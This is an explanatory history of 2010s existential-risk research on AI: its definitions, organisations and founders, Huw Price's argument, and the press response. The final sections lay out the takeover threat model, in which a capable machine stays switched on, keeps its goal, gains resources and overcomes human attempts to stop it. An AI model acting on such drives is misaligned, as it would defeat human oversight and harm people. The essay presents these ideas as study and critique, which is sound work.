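# Artificial intelligence as an existential risk in the research literature of the 2010s

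## What was existential-risk research, and which groups took up AI?

Existential-risk research is the study of events that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and of ways to make such events less likely. It took shape as an academic subject in the 2000s, largely through the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It grouped dangers that specialists had previously studied separately, such as nuclear war, asteroid impacts, pandemics and climate change, with several hypothetical technologies, including advanced artificial intelligence (AI). By the middle of the 2010s, five small organisations in the United States and Britain were working on AI, and they and people close to them wrote much of that decade's literature on AI as a threat to human survival.

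### Existential and global catastrophic risk

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, supplied the definition that the field still uses. An existential risk is one that could either annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom reached this definition by sorting dangers by scope and intensity. Existential risks are global in scope and terminal in intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk, from one person to all of humankind, and intensity is how badly the group suffers. People recover from an endurable harm or find ways to live with it, while a terminal harm kills them or cripples their lives for good. A stolen car is a personal and endurable harm, and genocide is a local and terminal one.

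The definition changed little afterwards. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2012, published in the journal *Global Policy* in 2013) added that the extinction must be premature and that the lost potential must be for desirable development. Extinction would not count if humanity had already achieved everything it could.

Global catastrophic risk is a broader and looser term than existential risk. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) used it for anything that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. An influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people would qualify, but an earthquake that killed 10,000 would not. They deliberately left the cutoff between those figures vague, though Baum (2009), reviewing the book, set it at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage.

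The 1918 influenza pandemic was a global catastrophe in this sense. It killed tens of millions of people across every inhabited continent, but within a generation the world's population was larger than before. An asteroid big enough to kill everyone would be an existential catastrophe, because nobody would be left to recover. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would also meet the definition, even with billions of people still alive. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as endurable, despite its horror, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

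That second half of the definition depends on a judgement about what human life is for. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom counted it as an existential disaster if humanity survived indefinitely but never reached "posthumanity", a condition in which technology has taken people far beyond their present capacities. Readers who see nothing tragic in a long, contented future with modest technology will disagree, and will list different existential risks. Counting extinction as a disaster depends much less on such a judgement, and the arguments about AI mostly concern extinction or a complete loss of human control.

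Usage also varied between groups. Baum (2015) said in a forum Q&A that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute focused on catastrophes that could cause major permanent harm, which is close to what others meant by existential risk. Two authors who appear to disagree about the size of a risk may therefore be measuring different things.

The early definitions also made it much easier to include AI. For Bostrom, a risk exists whenever the best available knowledge leaves some chance of disaster, even if later science shows that there was never any danger. His 2002 paper gives the example of the first atomic bomb test, before which some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have done so, but Bostrom still calls the test the first existential risk that people created. Bostrom and Cirkovic applied the same reasoning to particle colliders. They also argued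 that a field confined to risks with good statistics would miss many of the largest ones, and accepted that some analyses would have to rest on plausibility arguments, analogies and subjective judgement. Astronomers can estimate the frequency of asteroid impacts by counting craters, but nobody had a comparable record for hostile or badly designed machines, so work on AI was at the speculative end of the field, where errors are hard to detect.

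Researchers distinguished two levels of machine intelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person. The word "general" distinguishes it from a chess program, which may beat every human player but be unable to do anything else. A superintelligence is a machine that greatly outperforms people in nearly every intellectual field. Most of the arguments about extinction concern superintelligence, with AGI as the step before it. Bostrom's 2002 paper discussed the subject in one short paragraph, in a list of possible causes of extinction. In its example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and the machine converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator to do so, killing the person who asked.

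### Earlier warnings about machines

Human extinction is a fairly new idea. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, Beard and Torres (2024) point out that most naturalists doubted that any species could die out until Georges Cuvier identified mammoth and mastodon bones around 1800, and that religious accounts of the end of the world nearly always left survivors, on Earth or in an afterlife. They trace the first mention of a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines to an 1863 essay by the novelist Samuel Butler. Scientists began to consider human extinction seriously after 1945, as a possible result of nuclear weapons. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned in a joint manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race.

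The modern argument about the danger of intelligent machines starts with I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes. His paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965) described a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, including designing better machines. The paper was hopeful, and opened by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. Good wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, but acknowledged the danger by adding the condition that it be docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

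The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued in "The Coming Technological Singularity", a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993, that the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence would end the period in which people could foresee or direct events. He called that point the Singularity and named the physical extinction of humanity as one possible result. Three years later, the Canadian philosopher John Leslie published *The End of the World*, a book surveying the many ways humanity might die out, including replacement by intelligent machines.

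Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the subject to a much larger public with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules) and robotics shared a danger that nuclear weapons lacked, because their products might copy themselves, and he proposed that researchers give up some lines of work altogether. The astronomer Martin Rees covered a similar range of dangers in *Our Final Century* (2003), but gave far more space to biological accidents and terrorism than to artificial intelligence.

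These writers did not form a school, but several were in touch with the people who did. In the acknowledgements of his 2002 paper, Bostrom thanked Leslie for comments and Joy for discussions. He also thanked Brian Atkins, who in 2000 had helped to found the first organisation devoted to the problem.

### The organisations

That organisation was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in California, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Over the next three years Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer and theorist, concluded that such an AI would not share human values unless somebody worked out how to give them to it. The institute turned most of its research to that problem. Private donations funded it, and its best-known donor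 was the investor Peter Thiel. For years the institute put much of its effort into finding an audience. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning and AI that led to the online community LessWrong, and from 2006 the institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit.

Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in 2011, shifted the Singularity Institute's focus towards research. The institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) counted more than 30 research papers and promised to spend a much larger share of the money raised in 2013 on research. The institute had just sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate body, and had agreed to give up its name to avoid confusion. MIRI (2013) announced the new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on 30 January 2013. The organisation now argues that AI development should stop until somebody has solved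 the problem it began with.

The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford (the Oxford institute, from here on) had a more conventional setting. Bostrom founded it in 2005 with money from James Martin, a writer on computing and a donor to the university. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Martin's gift came to more than £70 million, and only a small part of it went to Bostrom. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), a history by one of the institute's longest-serving researchers, puts its share at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or around £200,000 a year.

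AI was not the institute's main focus at first. Sandberg records that its first major project, with European Union funding, dealt with the ethics of human enhancement, and that staff sometimes took on less relevant topics to bring in money. Members had discussed the danger from AI for years without making it a core part of their academic work. That changed after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk whose chapter on AI kept growing until it became a book of its own, *Superintelligence* (2014). In January 2011 the institute held its first conference explicitly about AI, and the speakers included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, a newly founded London company. It hired two technical researchers on AI safety, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. At its largest, shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic, it had about 40 staff. The Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and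 fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) in 2011. According to GCRI, they had met at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, the main professional body for people who assess risks of every kind. Their background made the institute different from the other groups. It is a think tank with no university behind it and depends on grants and donations. It treats AI as one hazard among several and considers what governments and companies could do in practice. It has stayed very small. In an annual report that appears alongside GCRI's *Summary of the 2024 Advising and Collaboration Program*, the two founders describe themselves as the whole remaining team in 2023.

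Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the programmer Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (the Cambridge centre) in 2012. Tallinn, who had made a fortune as a co-founder of Skype, supplied early funding. The three named AI, biotechnology and human damage to the environment as their subjects, and argued in public that machines might come to threaten human survival. Sandberg credits much of the practical work to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Oxford institute's administrator, who became the Cambridge centre's founding executive director while still travelling between the two cities. Rees was a former president of the Royal Society, and his standing made the topic harder to dismiss.

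Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which began work in the Boston area in 2014 under the physicist Max Tegmark. Its members did less research themselves and concentrated on bringing AI scientists together and giving out grants. The businessman Elon Musk donated $10 million for research on AI safety in January 2015, shortly after the institute's conference in Puerto Rico. Sandberg notes that Oxford researchers received $1.8 million from the first round of grants. Allowing for exchange rates, the Oxford institute got about as much from that round as it had from James Martin's original funding over six years.

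### How small the field was

Bostrom complained in 2002 that scholars had written more about the life habits of the dung fly than about existential risks. A decade later he reported that Scopus, a large database of academic literature, listed about 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction.

Bostrom's comparison between papers on human extinction and papers on dung beetles became a favourite in the field. It proves less than it seems to, because someone who studies asteroid orbits or the climatic effects of nuclear war is working on a possible cause of extinction but may never use the phrase "human extinction". *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?*, a later post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to direct money and careers to where they do most good), still found more on dung beetles. But the gap narrowed greatly when the search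 was widened to terms such as "existential risk", "supervolcano" and "asteroid detection", which raised the extinction count to 1,180, against 1,830 for dung beetles. Bostrom's figures are better evidence that hardly anyone studied human extinction as a subject in its own right.

The available head counts also suggest a small field. In its early years the Oxford institute had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. The Singularity Institute held a week-long research workshop in November 2012, later renamed the first MIRI workshop, for which MIRI (2013) listed four participants: Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California at Berkeley, and two engineers from Google. GiveWell, an American organisation that advises donors, looked into global catastrophic risks at about this time and relied mainly on conversations with Baum and with Carl Shulman of the Oxford institute. They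 came from two of the main organisations, but GiveWell called its inquiry cursory, so it is not a full count of the field.

The field had so few people that ideas spread quickly and received little outside criticism. The same people appear as authors, as employees of one group and advisers to another, and in each other's acknowledgements. Agreement between two of these organisations in 2012 was therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent laboratories would have been.

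### What AI could do around 2012

Such people could point to little evidence in the machines of the time. IBM's Watson had beaten two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, after a large team had spent years on that one task. Apple had put the voice assistant Siri on its phones the same year, and Siri could set an alarm or look up the weather but could not keep up with almost any real conversation. Google was testing self-driving cars with a person at the wheel. The best Go programs still needed a head start of several stones to beat a strong professional. In the autumn of 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won an annual contest in recognising objects in photographs, using a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of numerical connections. Their program's five best guesses missed the correct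 label about 15 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. Specialists immediately recognised the result's importance, and it set off the wave of investment in neural networks that followed. But the program could only sort pictures into a thousand categories. No system could write a sensible page on a subject chosen by the user, and most AI researchers regarded talk of superintelligence as a distraction from their work.

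## How did the Cambridge founders argue that AI could threaten human survival?

The founders of the Cambridge centre argued that people control the Earth because they are its most intelligent species, that machines might one day take their place, and that nobody had good reason to expect humanity to come through the change safely. The philosopher Huw Price gave the fullest statement of this argument in an essay for The New York Times, *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013). Price was new to the subject, having picked up the worry about eighteen months earlier from his fellow founder Jaan Tallinn. They worked out much of their case in public while they were trying to start the centre.

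### From a Copenhagen taxi to a Cambridge centre

In late August 2011 Tallinn spoke in Copenhagen at a conference of the Foundational Questions Institute, which funds research in physics and cosmology. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder heard the talk and described it on her blog, Backreaction, in *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). Tallinn had no doubt that people would soon create an AI superior to themselves, and worried that it would then wipe them out. Hossenfelder thought such an AI was much further off, because a machine would have to run as reliably as a human body for long enough to learn how the world works. She also expected any truly intelligent species to see that life is precious, and she asked why human extinction should bother anyone if something more intelligent took over. Price and Tallinn later replied to doubts like the first two, but took it for granted that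 human extinction would be bad.

Price shared a taxi with Tallinn in Copenhagen that summer. Tallinn told him that he spent much of his time trying to improve humanity's odds against AI, and that he thought himself as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. (In the account Price gave the university's press office, Tallinn thought the AI accident more likely, but only in his pessimistic moments.) Price already knew of the intelligence explosion, the idea that machine ability will grow very fast once machines can improve their own design, but he had never met anyone who treated it as a pressing problem, least of all someone with a solid career in software. Tallinn's success with Skype was weak evidence about machines that nobody had built, but it got Price's attention. Price was about to take up a chair at Cambridge, where he knew the astronomer Martin Rees, who had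 been warning about dangerous technologies for years. He decided he could help by bringing the two men together.

*The Intelligence Stairway* (Loveless, 2012), written for the University of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, reports a lecture Tallinn gave in Cambridge on 1 February 2012. The stairway is a series of agents that have controlled the planet's future, each of which created the one that replaced it. Self-replicating genetic material was the first, and humans are the third. Tallinn said that technological progress was overtaking evolution as the main force shaping the future. He expected AGI to come next, followed by an intelligence explosion and the end of human control.

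According to Loveless's report, Tallinn said that the probability of AGI was unknown but above zero. Hardly anyone could deny this, but it is also true of many things not worth worrying about. He made a much stronger claim that an ecological catastrophe was almost inevitable once people had lost control, and Loveless reports no argument for it. Tallinn thought AGI would most likely emerge by accident, from a bug in somebody's program, and estimated that about 300 people were able to create it. He was wrong about the route, since the most general AI systems of the 2020s came from companies that set out to build them and spent billions of dollars doing so.

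Price and Tallinn published their first joint statement, *Artificial intelligence*, on the website The Conversation in August 2012. It compares AI to a suspicious package. Police send in an expensive robot to check such packages, even though very few turn out to be bombs. The main reason people felt safe was that AI researchers had been promising too much for decades. Price and Tallinn replied that sceptics had once said the same about heavier-than-air flight, even though birds showed it was possible. They argued that brains likewise show that human-level intelligence can fit inside a skull, which sets a fixed bar for machines to reach. Meanwhile, the computing power of a chip was doubling every two years, and programs had already beaten people at chess and trivia games. They concluded that the "steeply rising curve" of computing power and the "horizontal line" of human intelligence "seem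 destined to intersect".

The image is weaker than it looks because a rising curve can flatten before it reaches the line, and the authors admitted that they did not know how wide the gap was. A chip's power is also a poor measure of what software running on it can do. Their conclusion has held up better than their reasoning. Programs that learn from enormous quantities of text can now do a very wide range of intellectual work, but nobody built them by copying a brain, the route the article mentioned for matching human performance around the middle of the century.

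The main risk described in the article was that machines could become better programmers than people. They could then take over the design of their successors, and technical progress would run at the speed of computers. As of late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies, so part of that scenario has already happened, though people still direct the work.

Price and Tallinn expected such machines to be indifferent to people rather than hostile. They argued that hostility, like the value people place on love, happiness and survival, comes from an evolutionary history that software does not share. They gave the example of gorillas, which are dying out mainly because people have changed the gorillas' surroundings to suit themselves, not because people hate them. This was a short, popular version of arguments about machine goals that Nick Bostrom and the American computer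 scientist Steve Omohundro had made in more detail. Price and Tallinn recognized that the comparison is imperfect because people will design the machines, whereas gorillas did not design people. They called this difference perhaps the best reason for optimism, since hundreds of developers were still building AI piece by piece and could make it safer if somebody worked out how.

### The launch and the "Terminator" headlines

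The University of Cambridge announced the proposed centre on 25 November 2012 in *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*. The centre was to study "extinction-level" risks from technology, including biotechnology, nanotechnology, extreme climate change and AI. Price warned of a "Pandora's box" moment with AGI that could be disastrous if people missed it. He agreed that nobody could predict this with certainty, and gave that uncertainty as the reason for doing research. He thought it made the danger worse that the subject sounded like science fiction, because serious people might then avoid it. Part of the plan was to lend the subject Cambridge's respectability.

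Price described the danger to reporters more carefully than the headlines suggest. He told the Associated Press that it came from "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us" (Hui, 2012, *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*). The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* carried much the same remark under a picture of the robot from the *Terminator* films. Fox News' *Terminator center to open at Cambridge University* said the university was opening a centre for "Terminator studies". Brooks (2012) joked in the New Statesman article *Waiting for the end of the world* that Cambridge had left it rather late, with the Mayan apocalypse due that month.

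*Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), a post on the forum LessWrong, listed news stories about the centre, and a reader checked 16 of them. Eight had a picture from the *Terminator* films, and eleven mentioned the films in the text. Only New Scientist's story had neither a *Terminator* picture nor a reference to Arnold Schwarzenegger or HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then at the Oxford institute, explained in the same discussion that the founders had planned the publicity and that the centre did not yet exist in any practical sense. It had no employees and was still raising its first funds.

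The launch text is partly responsible for the focus on robots. It opens with I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine, mentions his advice to the director of *2001*, and spends most of its length on AGI. It does little more than list the other dangers. Wendy Grossman, a technology journalist, was glad that somebody was thinking about such things, but complained in net.wars' *Robot wars* (2012) that everyone had fixed on killer robots when synthetic biology seemed to her a much more immediate danger. The killer machines that worried her were autonomous weapons. A soldier with seconds to decide will usually accept whatever a targeting computer recommends, even if the computer has no superhuman intelligence.

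Anders Sandberg of the Oxford institute thought the pictures did real damage. On Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, he described a "silliness heuristic", the habit of dismissing an idea because of what it superficially resembles. This saves time with most nonsense, but it depends on experience, so it is a poor guide to things that have never happened before. A red-eyed robot at the top of the page makes readers almost certain to apply it. Sandberg advised leading people slowly from one sensible proposition to the next, though he admitted this might take a lifetime. Price took roughly that approach in his essay two months later.

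### Price's argument

The essay starts with human intelligence, which Price regards as evolution's solution to a problem with very tight limits. The brain had to fit through a birth canal, survive in a body that moves around a dangerous world, run on a modest supply of energy, and develop by small mutations from whatever existed before. An engineer who could use other materials and didn't need to fit the result through a birth canal would face quite different limits. There is no reason to think that human intelligence is the highest or only possible kind.

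He then compares this intelligence to a mountain, such as Mount Fuji, on which people have lived for hundreds of generations. Its height above the surrounding country stands for how much more capable people are than other species, which is why people dominate them. Its shape stands for the character of human minds, which is closely tied to people's sense of who they are. Both have stayed nearly constant for many thousands of years, so people take them for granted in everything they know about living in the world.

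Price argues that technology may now raise or reshape human intelligence by altering human minds, or produce machines more intelligent than people. He reduces the argument to three propositions: the level and general shape of human intelligence are accidents of biology, human success and identity nevertheless depend on them, and technology is likely to provide ways around the biological limits. If all three are true, the most important constant in human life is about to change, and people have no experience from which to predict what happens next.

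The second proposition is less secure than Price makes it sound. If human brains have hardly changed for many thousands of years, brains alone cannot explain why human power over nature has grown so much in the last few hundred. Much of the explanation must lie in what people have built up and passed on, such as writing, science, trade and states. Price allows in a parenthesis that cultural inheritance may play a part, but does not pursue the point. A machine with a better brain and nothing else might be no more dominant than a very clever person alone on an island. But machines may not need to build up their own culture. One of Hossenfelder's readers pointed out in 2011 that a computer could take in all of Wikipedia in seconds. Developers have since trained their systems on Wikipedia and much of what else people have written, so in this respect the systems started with most of what humanity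 had accumulated.

The three propositions also do not imply extinction. Price lists several possible results: people living (or not) in a world run by machines, people with artificially extended minds, and descendants who are no longer human in any ordinary sense. He says it is not even clear who "we" would be. His argument supports the claim that something enormous may happen, but to show a threat to survival he also needs a reason to think the machines would do harm. For that he relies on the sort of case he and Tallinn had described in August.

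### Why he thought brains had no special protection

Price expected most resistance to the third proposition, that machines are likely to match or surpass the brain. Some critics said this claim was too vague to assess because nobody could define intelligence. Price advised asking what intelligence does instead of what it is. Roughly, it lets human beings control their environment better than any other species can. We can then ask, without defining intelligence, whether machines could do that job better. *NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI*, a post that shared the essay on LessWrong, approved of avoiding the word but found nothing in the essay that was new to the forum.

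Price gives the same reply to people who take comfort in the things that only humans can do. He argues that a computer could be dangerous even if it never wrote philosophy or appreciated the sublime. People who worried about AI often talked about "dumb optimizers", machines that pursue a simple goal with great skill. Price's example is an automated factory that makes IKEA furniture and calculates that it could make vastly more by taking over resources that people need to stay alive. "Dumb" describes only the factory's goal, since it would have to be extremely clever to take the world's resources away from eight billion people. Whether a machine could be that clever and still pursue only the goal of making furniture was one of the main points in dispute.

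Price imagined machines that might control the physical world without being able to write an essay. Later developments partly reversed this picture, as language models could write a passable philosophy essay several years before any robot could reliably tidy a kitchen.

Price also gave a more direct, two-part answer to those who thought that machines would never match brains. In the part he called the "blow to the head", he argued that nature has already produced intelligence in the material inside our skulls, where scientists can examine it. Anyone who understands how that material works will know, at least in principle, how to produce intelligence artificially. Price accepted that the task might prove too hard, or that biology might already have reached some fundamental maximum, but he would not bet his grandchildren's lives on either.

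The "blow from below" is a challenge to people who doubt that machines could match human intelligence. They must say how far they think machines can go, perhaps as far as a fish or an early mammal, and then name what biology did next that no machine could possibly do. Price had no idea what the answer could be. The argument shifts the burden of proof to the doubters, but it shows only that nobody has found a barrier in principle. Cost, time or sheer difficulty could still have held machines up for centuries. As it turned out, machines got past two of the obvious candidates for a barrier within about ten years, beating the best Go players and keeping up an ordinary conversation.

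### From no confidence to cause for concern

Price sees no compelling grounds for confidence that people would survive the transition in reasonable shape. Without such grounds, he writes, "I think we have cause for concern."

Ignorance about a danger is not enough by itself to justify concern, because there are no compelling grounds for confidence about most things that have never happened. Sandberg's blog post contains a test case, the danger that somebody might summon a demon. Hardly anyone would pay for research into that, however terrible the demon, because the chance is so low to begin with. In a sentence that the BBC quoted, the centre's first website came close to suggesting that ignorance was enough: the risks were hard to assess, "but that in itself seems a cause for concern", given the stakes.

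AI differs from demons because Price has evidence that very capable machines are a realistic prospect. Brains exist and consist of ordinary matter, and well-funded laboratories are trying to equal them. This is much weaker evidence that such machines would be harmful. For that, Price relies mainly on what humans have done to other species, which is a single case, and those species did not design humans, unlike people building AI.

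The philosopher Nicholas Agar later raised a different doubt in reply to Bostrom. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, Agar (2016) accepted that AI presents problems that nobody can yet solve, but argued that people can rationally expect to solve some unsolved problems. Engineers often begin large projects without knowing how they will finish them. If controlling intelligent machines is a problem of that kind, there are grounds for confidence even without a solution. This is a fair objection to alarm but a weaker one to research, because people usually expect a problem to be solved only when somebody is working on it, and in 2013 hardly anyone was. The number of researchers has since grown enormously. By late 2026 they have methods for training AI systems to behave well and for monitoring them, but the methods are still unreliable, so events have neither confirmed nor refuted Agar's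 optimism.

Whether the possibility of human extinction justifies concern also depends on what people are asked to do about it. Price wanted a small research centre that might "shift some probability from the bad side to the good". The possibility alone is a reasonable basis for that, since a few salaries cost very little. It does not support the odds Tallinn gave in the taxi, and it would not justify stopping AI research, which Price did not ask for.

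Tallinn compared guarding against catastrophe to wearing a seat belt, which most people agree is sensible even though an accident is unlikely and a belt occasionally makes an injury worse. Price added that people often leave the belt off in taxis, out of optimism or embarrassment, and he suspected that similar feelings kept them from thinking about catastrophes. He ended by asking readers to remember that all the children were in the back of the car.

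The comparison is reasonable for the cost of the research but weaker for the benefit. Manufacturers have tested seat belts on millions of drivers, while nobody in 2013 knew what an equivalent safeguard for AI would look like or whether it would work. The risk of making things worse was also greater than the comparison suggests. OpenAI's founders started the company in 2015 partly because they feared dangerous AI, and its release of ChatGPT in 2022 set off a commercial race to build more powerful systems.

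### Where the founders differed

The three founders did not agree about the danger of AI. Tallinn was the most alarmed, although Price says Tallinn was not always as pessimistic as he had been in the taxi. Price said he had no great expertise and had not seen a strong case for that degree of pessimism. He also reported, without criticism, that a Cambridge zoologist found the AI danger far-fetched and was much more afraid of designer bacteria.

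Ó hÉigeartaigh told LessWrong readers that Tallinn and Price were very concerned about AI, while Rees put biological risks first. In a 2012 radio interview for WNYC Studios, Rees listed nuclear war, bioterrorism, pandemics, cyberterrorism and climate change before adding that computer networks might "develop a mind of their own". When the interviewer asked which existential risk he considered least probable, he chose this last one, saying "I hope the runaway computer catastrophe is no probability, but I don't know." He still thought it worth studying, for the same reason that people insure a house they do not expect to burn down. Newspapers were illustrating articles about his centre with pictures of the Terminator at the time, and he said that the risks most appealing to journalists might be the least probable ones.

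The most prestigious founder publicly supported the concern about AI but ranked it low, so readers were wrong to take the launch as a sign that Cambridge's leading scientists feared AI above all else. All three founders did believe that the main dangers now came from human inventions, and they based the centre's first definition on that belief.

### Risks that are "our fault"

Price defined existential risks, roughly, as catastrophic risks to the human species that are "our fault", meaning that they arise from human technologies. Rees similarly described them to New Scientist as "threats to our very existence stemming from human activity" (Coghlan, 2012, *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction*). The definition left out asteroids and volcanic eruptions, although Price knew they could kill everyone. He thought scientists already understood these natural risks comparatively well and that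 they were probably minor compared with the technological ones. Rees said asteroids were no more likely to strike now than in the time of the Neanderthals.

This was a sensible way to divide up the work, but an awkward definition. Bostrom defines existential risks by what would be lost, whatever the cause, while Price defines them by their cause and leaves the size of the loss vague. Under Price's definition, it is unclear whether a permanent worldwide tyranny would count if everyone survived, and two equally deadly pandemics would fall into different categories if one began in a laboratory and the other in a bat. The definition suited AI well because intelligent machines are made by people.

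The centre soon moved towards the wider usage. In a later interview with the journalist Richard Sergay, Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then its executive director, defined an existential risk in nearly the same words as Bostrom and gave an asteroid impact as his first example. He kept the emphasis on technology, because very large natural disasters are rare and human powers are changing quickly. The centre now states on its *About us* page that it aims to reduce the risk of "human extinction or civilizational collapse", which is looser still because a collapsed civilisation might recover.

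### Price's later defence

Price returned to the argument in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2024), which grew out of a 2023 preprint he wrote with Matthew Connolly. By then governments were discussing extinction from AI, and *Nature* had published an editorial telling people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and deal with the harm AI was already doing. Price replied with a rule from safety engineering that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

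Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail, but managers overruled them the night before the launch. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests, as a very crude upper limit on risk, the record of commercial aviation, which is about one serious accident in ten million flights. This shows how strict he wants to be, but it doesn't give a usable number for AI, because airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and it is unclear what would count as one flight for AI.

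Under this rule, those who want to dismiss a danger of extinction need much stronger evidence than those who want to investigate it, because wrongly dismissing a real danger would be far worse than investigating a false one. Price recognises that anyone could abuse this reasoning by inventing a sufficiently horrible disaster, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. He answers that the probabilities people were claiming for an AI disaster were far from tiny, and that serious scientists such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley shared the concern. The 2013 essay tried to show directly why machines might be dangerous, whereas the later paper explicitly takes no side on that question and asks readers to listen to experts, who were themselves divided.

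Price's rule is more convincing as a reason to take a risk seriously than as a guide to how much attention it deserves. Engineered pandemics and nuclear war also meet his low threshold, and the rule gives no way to choose between them. Agar and Vilaça (2025) make this kind of objection in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, arguing that people have a limited capacity for worry and that a dramatic danger can take up more than its share. Price replied to *Nature* that present and future risks from AI are connected, and that regulators will have to deal with both. This answers critics who care about AI's present harms, but it does not help someone deciding between AI and a different problem.

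The centre now makes a broader and calmer case about AI than its founders did. *Risks from artificial intelligence*, a page on its website, divides the possible catastrophes into accidents, in which powerful systems do something their designers did not intend, and misuse, in which people use them to do harm or compete to build them first. The page omits the founders' examples of gorillas and furniture factories, describes the benefits of AI, and briefly mentions nearer problems such as bias and loss of privacy. It is also out of date. It still describes most AI systems as narrow tools that cannot adapt to a new kind of problem without a major redesign, and its example of recent progress is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that played only Go.

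## Why would a very capable machine endanger people without hating them?

The early writers on AI risk answered that a machine could kill people as a side effect of pursuing a goal that had nothing to do with them. Three authors had already worked out the reasoning behind Huw Price's example of the furniture factory. The first was Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, who drafted "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2006) as a chapter for the book that Bostrom and Cirkovic published in 2008. Steve Omohundro then explained in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) why machines with harmless goals might still do harm. Bostrom gave the two central claims their current names in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

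Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined these claims with an account of how a single machine might gain power over everyone else. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book for the journal *Futures*, says it follows its subtitle, "Paths, Dangers, Strategies", and places the argument under "Dangers". *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the field by Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), quotes Yudkowsky's best-known summary, in which the machine neither hates nor loves people, but they are made of atoms that it "can use for something else".

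### The argument

Taken together, the texts of Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom support this argument:

1. People will probably build a machine that is far better than they are at finding ways to reach a goal.
2. A machine can be that capable and still have almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Nobody knows how to state everything that people value, so the goal the machine ends up with will probably leave out something vital.
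4. Whatever its final goal, the machine will nearly always do better by staying switched on, keeping that goal and gaining resources (instrumental convergence).
5. A machine that capable could do these things even if people tried to stop it.

The conclusion is that the machine will probably take what people need to live, or remove people because they are in its way, unless somebody solves the problem in premise 3 first.

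In his essay, Price mostly argued for premise 1. Premise 5 depends partly on how quickly machines could improve themselves. Premise 2, that a capable machine with a strange goal is possible, is much more modest than the others. Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), a blog that reconstructed Bostrom's paper soon after it appeared, identified two theses that he defended openly and a third that he left implicit. In the blog's account, Bostrom argued that some of the best ways for a machine to achieve a benign final goal may not be benign.

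### Intelligence and goals

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else. Neither requires feelings. A chess program has the goal of winning in the sense that it picks the moves most likely to win.

Bostrom asks readers to imagine a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. His orthogonality thesis, named for the right angle between the axes, is that nearly every point on the graph represents a machine that could exist. A superintelligence's only goal could be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi forever. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple machine could not hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent machine with an urgent desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

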